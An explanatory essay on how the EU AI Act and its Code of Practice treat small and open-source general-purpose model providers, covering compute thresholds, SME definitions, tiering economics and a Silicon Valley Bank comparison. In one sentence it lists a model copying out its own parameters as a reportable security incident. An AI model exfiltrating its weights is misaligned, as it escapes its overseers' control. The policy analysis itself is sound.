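# Exempting or Assisting Small and Open-Source AI Providers: Competitiveness and Systemic Risk

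## The rules and the companies they reach

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Legislatures that regulate these models have to decide how to treat small developers and developers that publish their models for anyone to download. If a company of 40 people and a technology company of 100,000 release equally capable models, a legislature can exempt the smaller company from some or all of the duties that bind the larger one, because compliance is a heavier burden for a small staff. Or it can hold both to the same duties, because the two models can do the same harm, and help the smaller company comply.

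A company's size does not determine how dangerous its model is, and the European Union's AI Act, which supplies much of the vocabulary for this debate, measures the two separately. It classifies companies by staff and money, and models largely by the amount of computation used to train them. A company can therefore be in the lowest class for size while its model is in the highest class for risk, or the reverse.

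### Models and training compute

The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which a developer cannot easily check. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number used to train the model. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

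For a typical large language model the count follows from two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Another model has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceeds the threshold.

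A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. A model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act's heavier duties begin, would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for roughly four months. The number of people the company employs does not affect the result. The developer may use either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

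The 10²³ FLOP mark is only indicative. A speech-transcription system or chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the definition if that one task is all it does well. A model below the mark counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can handle a wide range of tasks. The mark also leaves out much academic work. The Commission listed several models below 10²³ FLOP as reference examples in its consultation draft, then dropped them because universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. Some of the smallest developers therefore have no model duties to be exempted from.

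### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A provider can be a company, a public body or one person, and can be based anywhere. It can charge for the model or give it away, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. When a consortium commissions and releases a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though the European Commission leaves that to case-by-case assessment.

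A company can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through a programming interface, as a chatbot on a website, or inside an app. Even a model that never leaves the company's own servers can count as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells.

Many small AI companies are downstream providers, which build products on someone else's model rather than training one from scratch. The Act's model duties do not apply to them merely for doing so, though they may have other duties as providers of AI systems, the Act's term for finished applications. The model duties do apply if a company alters the model heavily enough. As an indicative test, the Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For example,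 a start-up that takes a model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and trains it further on medical texts becomes a provider if the extra training exceeds 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the start-up cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

The European Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present. A company whose modification does reach it has to document only what it changed, and its copyright duties cover only the data it added. But if the original model was in the Act's higher class, the modified model is too, and the company takes on the heavier duties.

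### Two levels of duty

The lower level, in Article 53 of the Act, applies to general-purpose models of every size above the floor. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to regulators on request;
- give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights-holders who have opted out of data mining;
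- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. These duties are mostly paperwork and disclosure, and they do not require the provider to show that the model is safe.

The upper level of obligations, in Article 55, applies to models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and can cause large-scale harm across the Union, for instance to public health or security. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate these risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Reportable incidents include serious breaches in which someone steals the model's parameters or the model itself copies them out. The work begins with the main training run and continues for as long as the model is in use, and it could occupy a noticeable share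 of the staff at a company of 40 people.

A model belongs to the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the field advances. The Act presumes that a model meets it once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed this threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notification can be due before training ends.

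A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, despite its training compute, does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards have made the model harmless will not work, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risk and that the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. That power matters because, as the Commission concedes, compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

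Neither the 10²³ nor the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold depends on the provider's size. The 40-person company joins the giant in the upper level if it trains a model past 10²⁵ FLOP, and the giant's more modest models stay in the lower level. Any relief the Act gives small companies must come from its other provisions.

### What counts as a small company

Those provisions need a definition of small, which the Act lacked until 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to define small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps (SMCs), which are companies that have just outgrown SME status. Both definitions refer to existing Commission recommendations. The European Parliament (2026) restated the SME ceilings in a report on mid-cap companies, and the European Commission's *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets the SMC ceilings.

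| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | under 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| SMC, under the AI Act | under 750, and not an SME | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |
| SMC, under the separate Omnibus IV package | under 1,000, and not an SME | up to €200 million | up to €172 million |

The last row explains why published accounts of the SMC limits disagree. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) has higher ceilings, but it amends the EU's data protection regulation and several other laws, not the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted the package on 24 November, and the Council had yet to adopt it formally, according to *Imprese*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the Council adopts it, a company with 800 staff and a turnover of €160 million would be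 a small mid-cap under the data protection regulation but a large company under the AI Act.

A company under the staff limit in the table has to stay below only one of the two financial ceilings. A laboratory with 40 employees, €20 million in annual sales and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank is therefore still an SME, even though it is far over the balance-sheet limit and could pay for a very large training run. The definitions date from a time when staff and turnover were a fair guide to what a company could do, and they are a weaker guide in AI.

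The ownership rules close part of this gap. Under the European Commission's SME and SMC definitions, a company must count its owners' staff and turnover as well as its own. If a parent holds a majority of the votes, all of the parent's staff and turnover count. If another company holds 25% or more without control, a proportionate share counts. A technology giant with 100,000 employees and a 30% stake in a laboratory would add 30,000 people to the laboratory's headcount, and the laboratory would no longer qualify under either definition. A venture capital fund can hold more than 25% without its figures counting, provided that it does not control the company. A start-up that raised its money from such funds can therefore keep its status, while one that sold the same stake to a cloud company would lose it.

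A company that outgrows the ceilings also keeps its category until it has exceeded them in two consecutive accounting periods. That is a long time in AI, where a new model can multiply a developer's revenue within months.

### Open-weight and open-source models

Openness is a third property, independent of size and capability. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, whatever the licence. Open-source status under the AI Act is narrower, because it also depends on the licence terms, on what information is made public and on the model not being monetised. A model that anyone can download but whose licence allows only research use is open-weight but not open-source.

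The distinction between open-source and open-weight models matters because only open-source models qualify for the Act's exemption, which lifts some of the Article 53 duties and does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers lose control over copies of any model whose weights they release, whatever the licence. Large companies publish open models too, so an exemption for openness is not a small-business measure, even if small businesses are among those who benefit.

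### When the rules took effect

The EU phased in the duties on model providers over several years:

- **August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **July 2025:** the Code of Practice appears, a voluntary text by which providers can show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The Commission issues its guidelines on 18 July.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties begin to apply to newly released models, without fines for the first year.
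- **July 2026:** the EU amends the Act, with effect from 27 July.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin.
- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as biometrics, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change Articles 53 and 55 or the enforcement date for models.

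Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It acts through the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

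## Four ways to treat a small provider

A law could require an outside laboratory to test every general-purpose model before the provider releases it. The testers would check whether the model could, for example, help someone produce a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers, and the provider would have to fix any serious problem they found. The legislature could treat a small provider in four ways.

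Under a *full exemption*, the provider has no obligations. It can release the model without testing it, or pay for as much testing as it likes.

*Tiering* gives the small provider a lighter duty. Outside testers might spend a week testing its model for the most dangerous capabilities, instead of the three months they would spend evaluating a large provider's model. The shorter evaluation costs less, but the testers will miss some problems they would have found in three months.

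A legislature can also ask for *the same safety result by a simpler procedure*. The small provider's model must pass the same tests to the same standard, but the provider files a short standard form instead of a long report, or sends one set of results to several regulators. This reduces paperwork, but the same safety result is hard to guarantee because a step that looks like paperwork sometimes catches mistakes. For example, a provider that has to write out how it prepared the model for testing may notice that it prepared it wrongly. A simpler procedure that lets dangerous models through more often is a form of tiering.

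The remaining option, *equal compliance*, gives small providers the same duties as large ones, including the full evaluation and procedure. The state helps by paying part of the cost, lending them computing power or running the tests itself.

The choice matters most when a small provider has built a dangerous model. Under a full exemption, no outside tester sees the model before release. Under tiering, outside testers examine it but may not spend long enough to find the danger. Under a simpler procedure or equal compliance, they are as likely to find the danger as they would be in a large provider's model, and the remaining dispute is over the cost and who pays it. Lawmakers can also choose a different approach for each duty. For example, they could exempt small providers from publishing a summary of their training data but still require the full evaluation.

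### The economics of size-based rules

Lighter rules for small firms are much older than AI regulation, although theorists had paid them little attention, as Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*, observed. The economic case for them starts from fixed costs. The legal scholar Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter* (2004), imagines a Federal Footwear Agency that limits how high basketball shoes let players jump, so that fewer of them hurt themselves on landing. Every manufacturer has to read the rule and redesign its shoes, which costs about the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the cost of extra materials grows with output. The benefit depends entirely on how many pairs people wear. In symbols:

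Cost = F + a × S

Benefit = b × S

Here F is the fixed cost, S is the size of the regulated activity, a is the variable cost per unit of size and b is the benefit per unit. The cost exceeds the benefit, and a regulator that wants the largest net benefit should exempt the firm, when

S < F / (b − a)

If the redesign costs €100,000, the materials cost €1 a pair and each pair prevents €5 of injuries, the cut-off is 25,000 pairs. A manufacturer of 10,000 pairs would spend €110,000 to prevent €50,000 of injuries.

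The relationships need not be linear. If a rule has some fixed cost, and its benefit shrinks to nothing as the regulated activity does, then below some size its cost exceeds its benefit. Tiering lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. Bradford's example is a building code that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings but only the signs in very small ones. Even the signs have a fixed cost, so some buildings will be too small to justify them.

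Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, reached a similar view by modelling a regulator that taxes harmful activity, where collecting the tax imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. If compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules can in certain circumstances be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. According to Bradford, they also warned that tiering keeps inefficient small firms in business and tempts larger firms to shrink to qualify. An Australian Treasury article by Douglas and Land Pejoska, *Regulation and small business*, likewise found that tiering can raise the net benefit of regulation but gives firms a reason not to grow past the threshold.

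The law professor Richard Pierce rejected special treatment altogether in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). In Bradford's account, Pierce argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation aims to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. He judged a rule by whether its benefits exceeded its costs, and thought a rule that failed this test should not exist. *Big Is Beautiful*, a later book from the American technology think tank ITIF, is also sceptical of favours for small firms, and holds that small-business pressure groups distort public policy at least as much as large firms do.

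Bradford replies that even a rule worth having overall can do more harm than good when applied to some firms, and that the regulator should exempt those firms. He thinks this holds even if small firms do more harm for their size, because a firm that does almost nothing does almost no harm, however careless it is, while its fixed cost of compliance stays the same.

For AI models, this reply depends on what S measures. An employer with five workers can underpay at most five people, but a company with 40 employees and enough money for chips can release a model that millions of people use. If S is the provider's headcount, the benefit of evaluating the model does not shrink towards zero as S falls, so there may be no cut-off, and Pierce's objection is much stronger than it is for shoes.

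Bradford wants regulators to measure size by whatever the benefit of regulation grows with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount discharged for a pollution limit. He accepts a proxy such as sales only if it correlates strongly with that measure. He concedes in a footnote that a lift could do more good in a building that only two people enter than in a busy one, if both of those people are disabled. For a general-purpose model, the relevant measure is closer to what the model can do and how many people can access it. Training compute tracks capability imperfectly, but better than headcount does. Bradford's argument is therefore a good case for exempting weak models but a poor one for exempting small companies that have strong models.

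Exemptions also have administrative costs. Regulators have to check who qualifies as well as enforce the rule, and companies have to work out whether they are exempt. This can be laborious, as the ownership rules in the EU's definition of an SME show. Outsiders may also need to know who is exempt. A downstream provider, for example, would want to know whether anyone had evaluated the model it was building on. In Bradford's analysis, a regulator should exempt a class of firms only if the saving also exceeds these costs.

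### When compliance costs more than the harm it prevents

For one model and one duty, the test comes down to a single comparison. The law should exempt the provider if

C > Δp × H

where C is the cost of compliance, Δp is the amount by which compliance lowers the probability of a disaster, and H is the harm the disaster would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the outside evaluation costs €3 million and cuts the probability of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would do €10 billion of harm, the evaluation prevents €1 million of harm on average, and the law should exempt the provider. If a disaster caused by the same provider would do €100 billion of harm, the same evaluation prevents €10 million of harm on average, and the law should require it. The evaluation breaks even when the disaster would do €30 billion of harm.

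People who accept this test can still disagree about exemptions because they use different numbers. Someone who thinks the evaluation cuts the probability by only 1 in 100,000 would exempt the provider even in the €100 billion case, since the expected saving falls to €1 million. Nobody can measure such a probability directly. Bradford quotes a judgment that most benefit estimates for social regulation are "guesstimates", even though much of that regulation deals with hazards officials can observe, such as factory smoke.

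The company's ability to pay the €3 million is not part of the test. According to Bradford, if regulating a firm brings more benefit than cost, the law should not exempt it merely because compliance would put it out of business. But the cost of closure does count, including the value of what the firm would have gone on to produce. Avoiding that loss is a separate economic reason for public help. Suppose that, in the €100 billion case, a provider cannot raise the money and abandons a model that would have been worth €50 million to its users. A €3 million grant would keep the model available and still achieve the €10 million reduction in expected harm.

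The table compares the four options using the same arithmetic and some further invented figures. The lighter evaluation costs €0.5 million and achieves 60% of the reduction in risk, while the simpler procedure costs €2 million and achieves all of it. The last row assumes that a public body spends €10 million on a testing system for ten providers, each of which spends another €0.5 million running it on its own model.

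| Option | Cost per provider | Net benefit if the harm is €10 billion | Net benefit if the harm is €100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | none | 0 | 0 |
| Tiering | €0.5 million | +€0.1 million | +€5.5 million |
| Simpler procedure | €2 million | −€1 million | +€8 million |
| Identical duty with a grant | €3 million | −€2 million | +€7 million |
| Identical duty with shared tools | €1.5 million | −€0.5 million | +€8.5 million |

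On these figures, tiering is narrowly the best choice if the worst case is €10 billion. At €100 billion, every alternative beats exemption, but tiering is the worst of them because its lighter evaluation leaves €4 million of expected harm. Different figures would change the ranking. For example, a very cheap simplified procedure would be the best choice in both cases.

The grant shifts the €3 million cost from the company to the taxpayer but doesn't reduce it. It can keep a company in business, but it can't justify a duty whose costs exceed its benefits. Shared tools can reduce the cost if enough companies use them. With ten users, the cost per provider is half that of a separate evaluation. With three, it would be about €3.8 million, more than a separate evaluation would cost.

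Private firms sometimes achieve the same saving without the state. Bradford mentions standardised pension plans that American contractors sold to small employers, which cost less than individually designed ones because the contractor spread the design cost over all its clients. Small firms can also save by merging. In one of his examples, five small firms would each pay 100 to prevent harm worth 90, which favours exempting them if they stay separate. A single firm five times as large would pay 350 to prevent harm worth 450, so the regulator should apply the rule if the five can merge for less than 100. The cost of merging has to include any loss of competition, which would be a serious concern for AI, since supporters of exemptions usually want more competitors.

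### Silicon Valley Bank

The US Congress has relaxed banking rules by size. The 2018 Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the main threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, decide how much to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range, with roughly $200 billion, when it failed in March 2023.

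The bank had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many of its customers were venture-backed technology companies that could withdraw their money at the same time. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on 10 March, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

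Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, three times the average for its peers. The review also found that the Fed's "tailoring" of its rules after the 2018 Act, together with a shift in supervisory policy, had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

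Tailoring had lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements, so it could operate with a smaller cushion against losses and withdrawals. *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) reports that, according to the review, higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Barr concluded that stronger standards should apply to a broader set of banks (Sagalow, 2023).

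The Fed later hired a consulting firm, Starling Advisory Group, to re-examine the case. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced the first findings in September 2026. She said supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. She also said the 2018 tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history and clear the way for more deregulation, and the Fed did not release the full text.

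In June, before the new review reported its findings, Campbell (2026) described doubts about it in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Campbell's later article, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), described the September findings as largely an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a second instalment, which Bowman summarised in testimony published on 30 November, Starling found that staff had taken substantial action but failed to solve the bank's problems. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that Starling attributed this to divided authority between the Fed's Board and the regional Reserve Banks. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames the Board on different grounds, arguing that its own decisions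 created the conditions for the collapse.

The two reviews contradict each other on whether tailoring weakened supervision. But Bowman's statement was about why supervisors were slow, and it does not affect the 2023 finding that the bank had faced lower capital and liquidity requirements. At most, the case supports the conclusion that lighter rules probably left the bank with less margin for error, and that a bank with so many open warnings might have failed under stricter rules too. One failure cannot show that Congress was wrong to raise the threshold, because the test above also requires knowing what the change saved at all the other banks.

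The comparison with AI is loose. A bank's assets measure its size and, roughly, the damage its failure can do, so an asset threshold is more like the AI Act's compute threshold than its size limits for SMEs. Congress moved a threshold that tracked risk imperfectly, but an AI exemption based on headcount might not track risk at all.

Silicon Valley Bank is a case of tiering, because it had lighter requirements than the largest banks but was not exempt. Examiners had recorded its problems before it collapsed, whereas an AI provider fully exempt from outside evaluation might have nobody recording its problems. During the bank run, officials could close the bank and protect deposits above the usual $250,000 limit, but they could not do anything comparable for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

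AI developers can also cross a threshold faster than banks usually do. A provider with enough chips can pass the AI Act's upper compute threshold within months, while the Fed is preparing a proposal to adjust some of its fixed-dollar limits every five years for inflation and economic growth.

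## How EU law treats small model providers

A company with 40 employees that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties under Article 55 of the AI Act as Google or OpenAI, and no article exempts it for being small. The relief it can get mostly affects its reporting and management structure, and nearly all of it is in the voluntary Code of Practice, not in the Act.

### The 2023 negotiations

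The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, added rules for general-purpose AI in its negotiating position of December 2022, but exempted SMEs that had no partner or linked companies. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties on every provider of a "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large general-purpose model, including SMEs and providers that released their models under open-source licences.

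In October 2023 the negotiators moved towards a compromise in which the heaviest duties would apply only to the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and in a joint paper in November they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards (short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails) and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications because the risks came from the uses of AI rather than from the underlying technology.

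Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, were the best-known French and German developers of language models. Their chief executives, Arthur Mensch and Jonas Andrulis, argued publicly for regulating applications instead of models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Press reports linked the companies' lobbying to their governments' position. But the governments had their own industrial reasons for wanting European rivals to the American laboratories, so it is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made.

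The three governments wanted light rules for all providers and did not ask for an exemption for small companies. They opposed a code of conduct that would bind only the large, mostly American providers, because they thought customers would trust exempt European providers less.

The case for regulating models as well as applications is that a single model can be used in thousands of products. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later compared models to car engines, which regulators hold to common safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* points out that European start-ups and SMEs depend heavily on models from larger, mostly foreign providers and have little bargaining power over what those providers tell them.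 Self-regulation would have spared Mistral some work, but it could have left these smaller companies with less information about the models they were building on.

The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for models and made codes of practice a way to comply with them, not a substitute. The compute threshold gave small companies some protection in practice. Mistral's first model, released that September, had 7.3 billion parameters. It would have needed about 230 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. But Mistral had this protection because of the size of its model, and would lose it by training a large enough one.

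In February 2024, weeks after the member states endorsed the text of the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had presented itself as an independent European alternative to American technology firms. The investment was far too small to change Mistral's size class, because an investor's staff count toward a company's headcount only if the investor holds a stake of at least 25%.

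### Relief in the Act and the Code

The Act makes allowances for small model providers in two places. Article 56(5) requires the reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect participants' differences in size and capacity. Recital 109 adds that compliance should take account of the provider's size and that SMEs should have simpler ways to comply. Neither passage removes a duty. A recital also creates no rights of its own, because its role is to explain the law.

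The details are in the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), set out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter mentions SMEs and small mid-caps (SMCs) in these places:

| Part of the chapter | What other providers do | What SMEs and SMCs may do |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (h) | Follow the chapter in full | Comply in simpler ways where proportionate, with possible exemption from some reporting |
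| Measure 3.5 | Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release | Ask the AI Office for support or resources |
| Commitment 7 | Send the AI Office a full report on the model and its risks | Give less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Measure 8.1, oversight | Assign it to a board committee or an independent body | Assign it mainly to one board member |
| Measure 8.1, monitoring | Appoint an executive who does not also run research or products | Give the task to at least one executive |
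| Measure 8.1, assurance | Appoint someone such as a head of internal audit, with supporting staff | Have the board review the risk process periodically |
| Appendix 3.5 | Have outside evaluators test the model | Ask the AI Office for support or resources |

Recital (h) suggests that small companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but neither it nor any later measure in the chapter identifies which ones. The recital also does not specify who would grant the exemption. The only concrete relief on reporting is that small companies may write a less detailed model report.

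That permission could still save a lot of work. The full report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safeguards and their limits, and give the results of every relevant evaluation with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A small provider can shorten it only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". A laboratory with 40 employees and €1 billion in the bank counts as an SME if its sales are low enough, but it would struggle to argue that it lacked the capacity to write the full report.

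Measure 8.1 has no such condition, so the same laboratory could use all three management concessions. The one on oversight probably reduces safety very little, because a company of 40 people may have only three or four board members, and a risk committee would have mostly the same members. The concession on monitoring could matter more. In a large company, the executive who monitors risk must not be in charge of research or product development, so that nobody checks their own work. The sentence on SMEs and SMCs does not repeat this ban. If the ban does not apply to them, a head of research who is eager to release a model could also monitor its dangers.

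The rest of the chapter applies to small companies in full. Their evaluations must meet the same scientific standard, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them under the chapter. Evaluators need a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or the equivalent. Small companies must also protect unreleased parameters against threats that include a team of ten skilled hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If their model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days. The deadline is five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

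### Outside evaluation

Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to use independent evaluators in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for and must not depend on the provider financially or managerially. The provider must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. A test of the public version alone might measure only how well the model refuses requests, and a determined attacker may be able to remove the refusals.

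A provider of any size can release a model without using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The second is when the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", which the next part explains.

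The appendix does not mention price, so a small company that found good evaluators but could not pay them might argue that it had failed to appoint them. However, the exception seems meant for a shortage of qualified people. The company could also ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office "may" provide support or resources, but the chapter does not give the company a right to them, and it sets no budget or deadline for an answer.

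Appendix 3.5 holds small providers to the same requirements as large ones and offers them assistance without guaranteeing it. Measure 3.5 repeats the offer for the period after release, when a provider must keep giving outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of its model.

### The "similarly safe or safer model"

Appendix 2 lets a provider skip some of the work if its model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, in five steps:

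1. It chooses a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
2. It checks that it knows enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this if the provider developed the reference itself, or if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
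3. It works out how each model could cause the harm in question, and looks for any materially different scenario that the new model makes possible.
4. It compares the models on up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider can disregard a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
5. It looks for any other difference that could make the new model more dangerous, such as weaker safeguards or a different architecture.

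The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

If a company's new model matches an older one on biological risks but is much better at finding flaws in software, the company can skip outside evaluation for the biological risks but needs it for cyber-attacks. If the model passes the comparison for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. It still has to assess the model itself and explain the comparison to the AI Office.

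None of the steps depends on the company's size. Google could use the route for a cheap model that is weaker than its earlier ones, while a laboratory of 40 people with the most capable model in the world could not. This fits the cost-benefit test in the previous section better than a headcount limit does. If a model adds little to the danger that existing models pose, an outside evaluation will usually prevent little harm, whoever the provider is.

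The comparison is only as reliable as the reference model, which can be a model released before July 2025 that never went through the chapter's risk assessment. Light-weight benchmarks can also miss a capability that a longer evaluation would have found.

The route may also be easier for established companies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a statement in which the Code's chairs name OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model subject to systemic-risk duties. Because o3 was on the market before July 2025, OpenAI can propose it as a reference for a later, weaker model. A start-up can do the same only if OpenAI gives it enough information about o3. A company releasing its first model has no earlier models of its own to compare with, so it depends on other developers having published enough detail about theirs.

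A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it is more dangerous than its provider thought. All providers that relied on it then have six months to find another reference model or do the work they had skipped. A small company could have to arrange an outside evaluation at short notice because of a discovery about somebody else's model.

Commitment 6, on security, contains a similar exception. A provider does not have to protect a model from theft under the Code if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing it. Both small and large companies can use this exception if their models are some way behind the best open-weight ones.

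### Complaints about the drafts

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed proportionality to the provider's size as a drafting principle. It proposed simpler ways to comply for small companies with less money than the developers of the most advanced models. Under that wording, a 40-person laboratory with €1 billion might not have qualified. The final version of the chapter refers to size and capacity instead, and extends the relief to small mid-cap companies (SMCs).

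ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small app developers, was not satisfied with the principle and complained that SMEs were "still being sidelined in practice". (Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the group's funding came from Apple.) It objected mainly to draft Measure II.4.5, which required evaluations to meet a standard comparable to that of leading scientific journals or major machine-learning conferences. An SME that lacked the expertise or money to do so could depart from the standard only if it notified the AI Office and agreed on an alternative with it.

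The association thought many SMEs had no lawyers to conduct such a negotiation. The draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative, and the AI Office's future capacity was unknown. The association asked for guidance tiered by company size, templates and checklists, and fixed timelines for dealings with the AI Office. ACT | The App Association (2024) had already requested templates and clearer concessions for SMEs the previous November.

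The final text removed the negotiated alternative, which was the draft's only option for small companies that could not meet the evaluation standard, and did not add an easier one. Appendix 3.1 requires every provider to make its evaluations internally valid, applicable to the real world and reproducible, with no exception for SMEs. The final text also drops the draft's comparison with journals and conferences, so the standard may be easier for everyone to meet.

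The chapter has no guidance tiered by company size, no checklist for small companies and no deadline for the AI Office to answer their requests for help. The Code's separate transparency chapter does include a form for documenting models, but the third draft already had it.

ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025) went further in May, asking that outside evaluation be optional, especially for open-source models, and that providers not have to forecast when their models would reach higher levels of risk. The final chapter kept both requirements. The comments also pointed out that SMEs were likely to modify other companies' models, and that there was no standard way to separate the effects of a modification from the original model's behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines, published two months later, partly addressed this concern with the one-third compute test, which few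 modifications meet.

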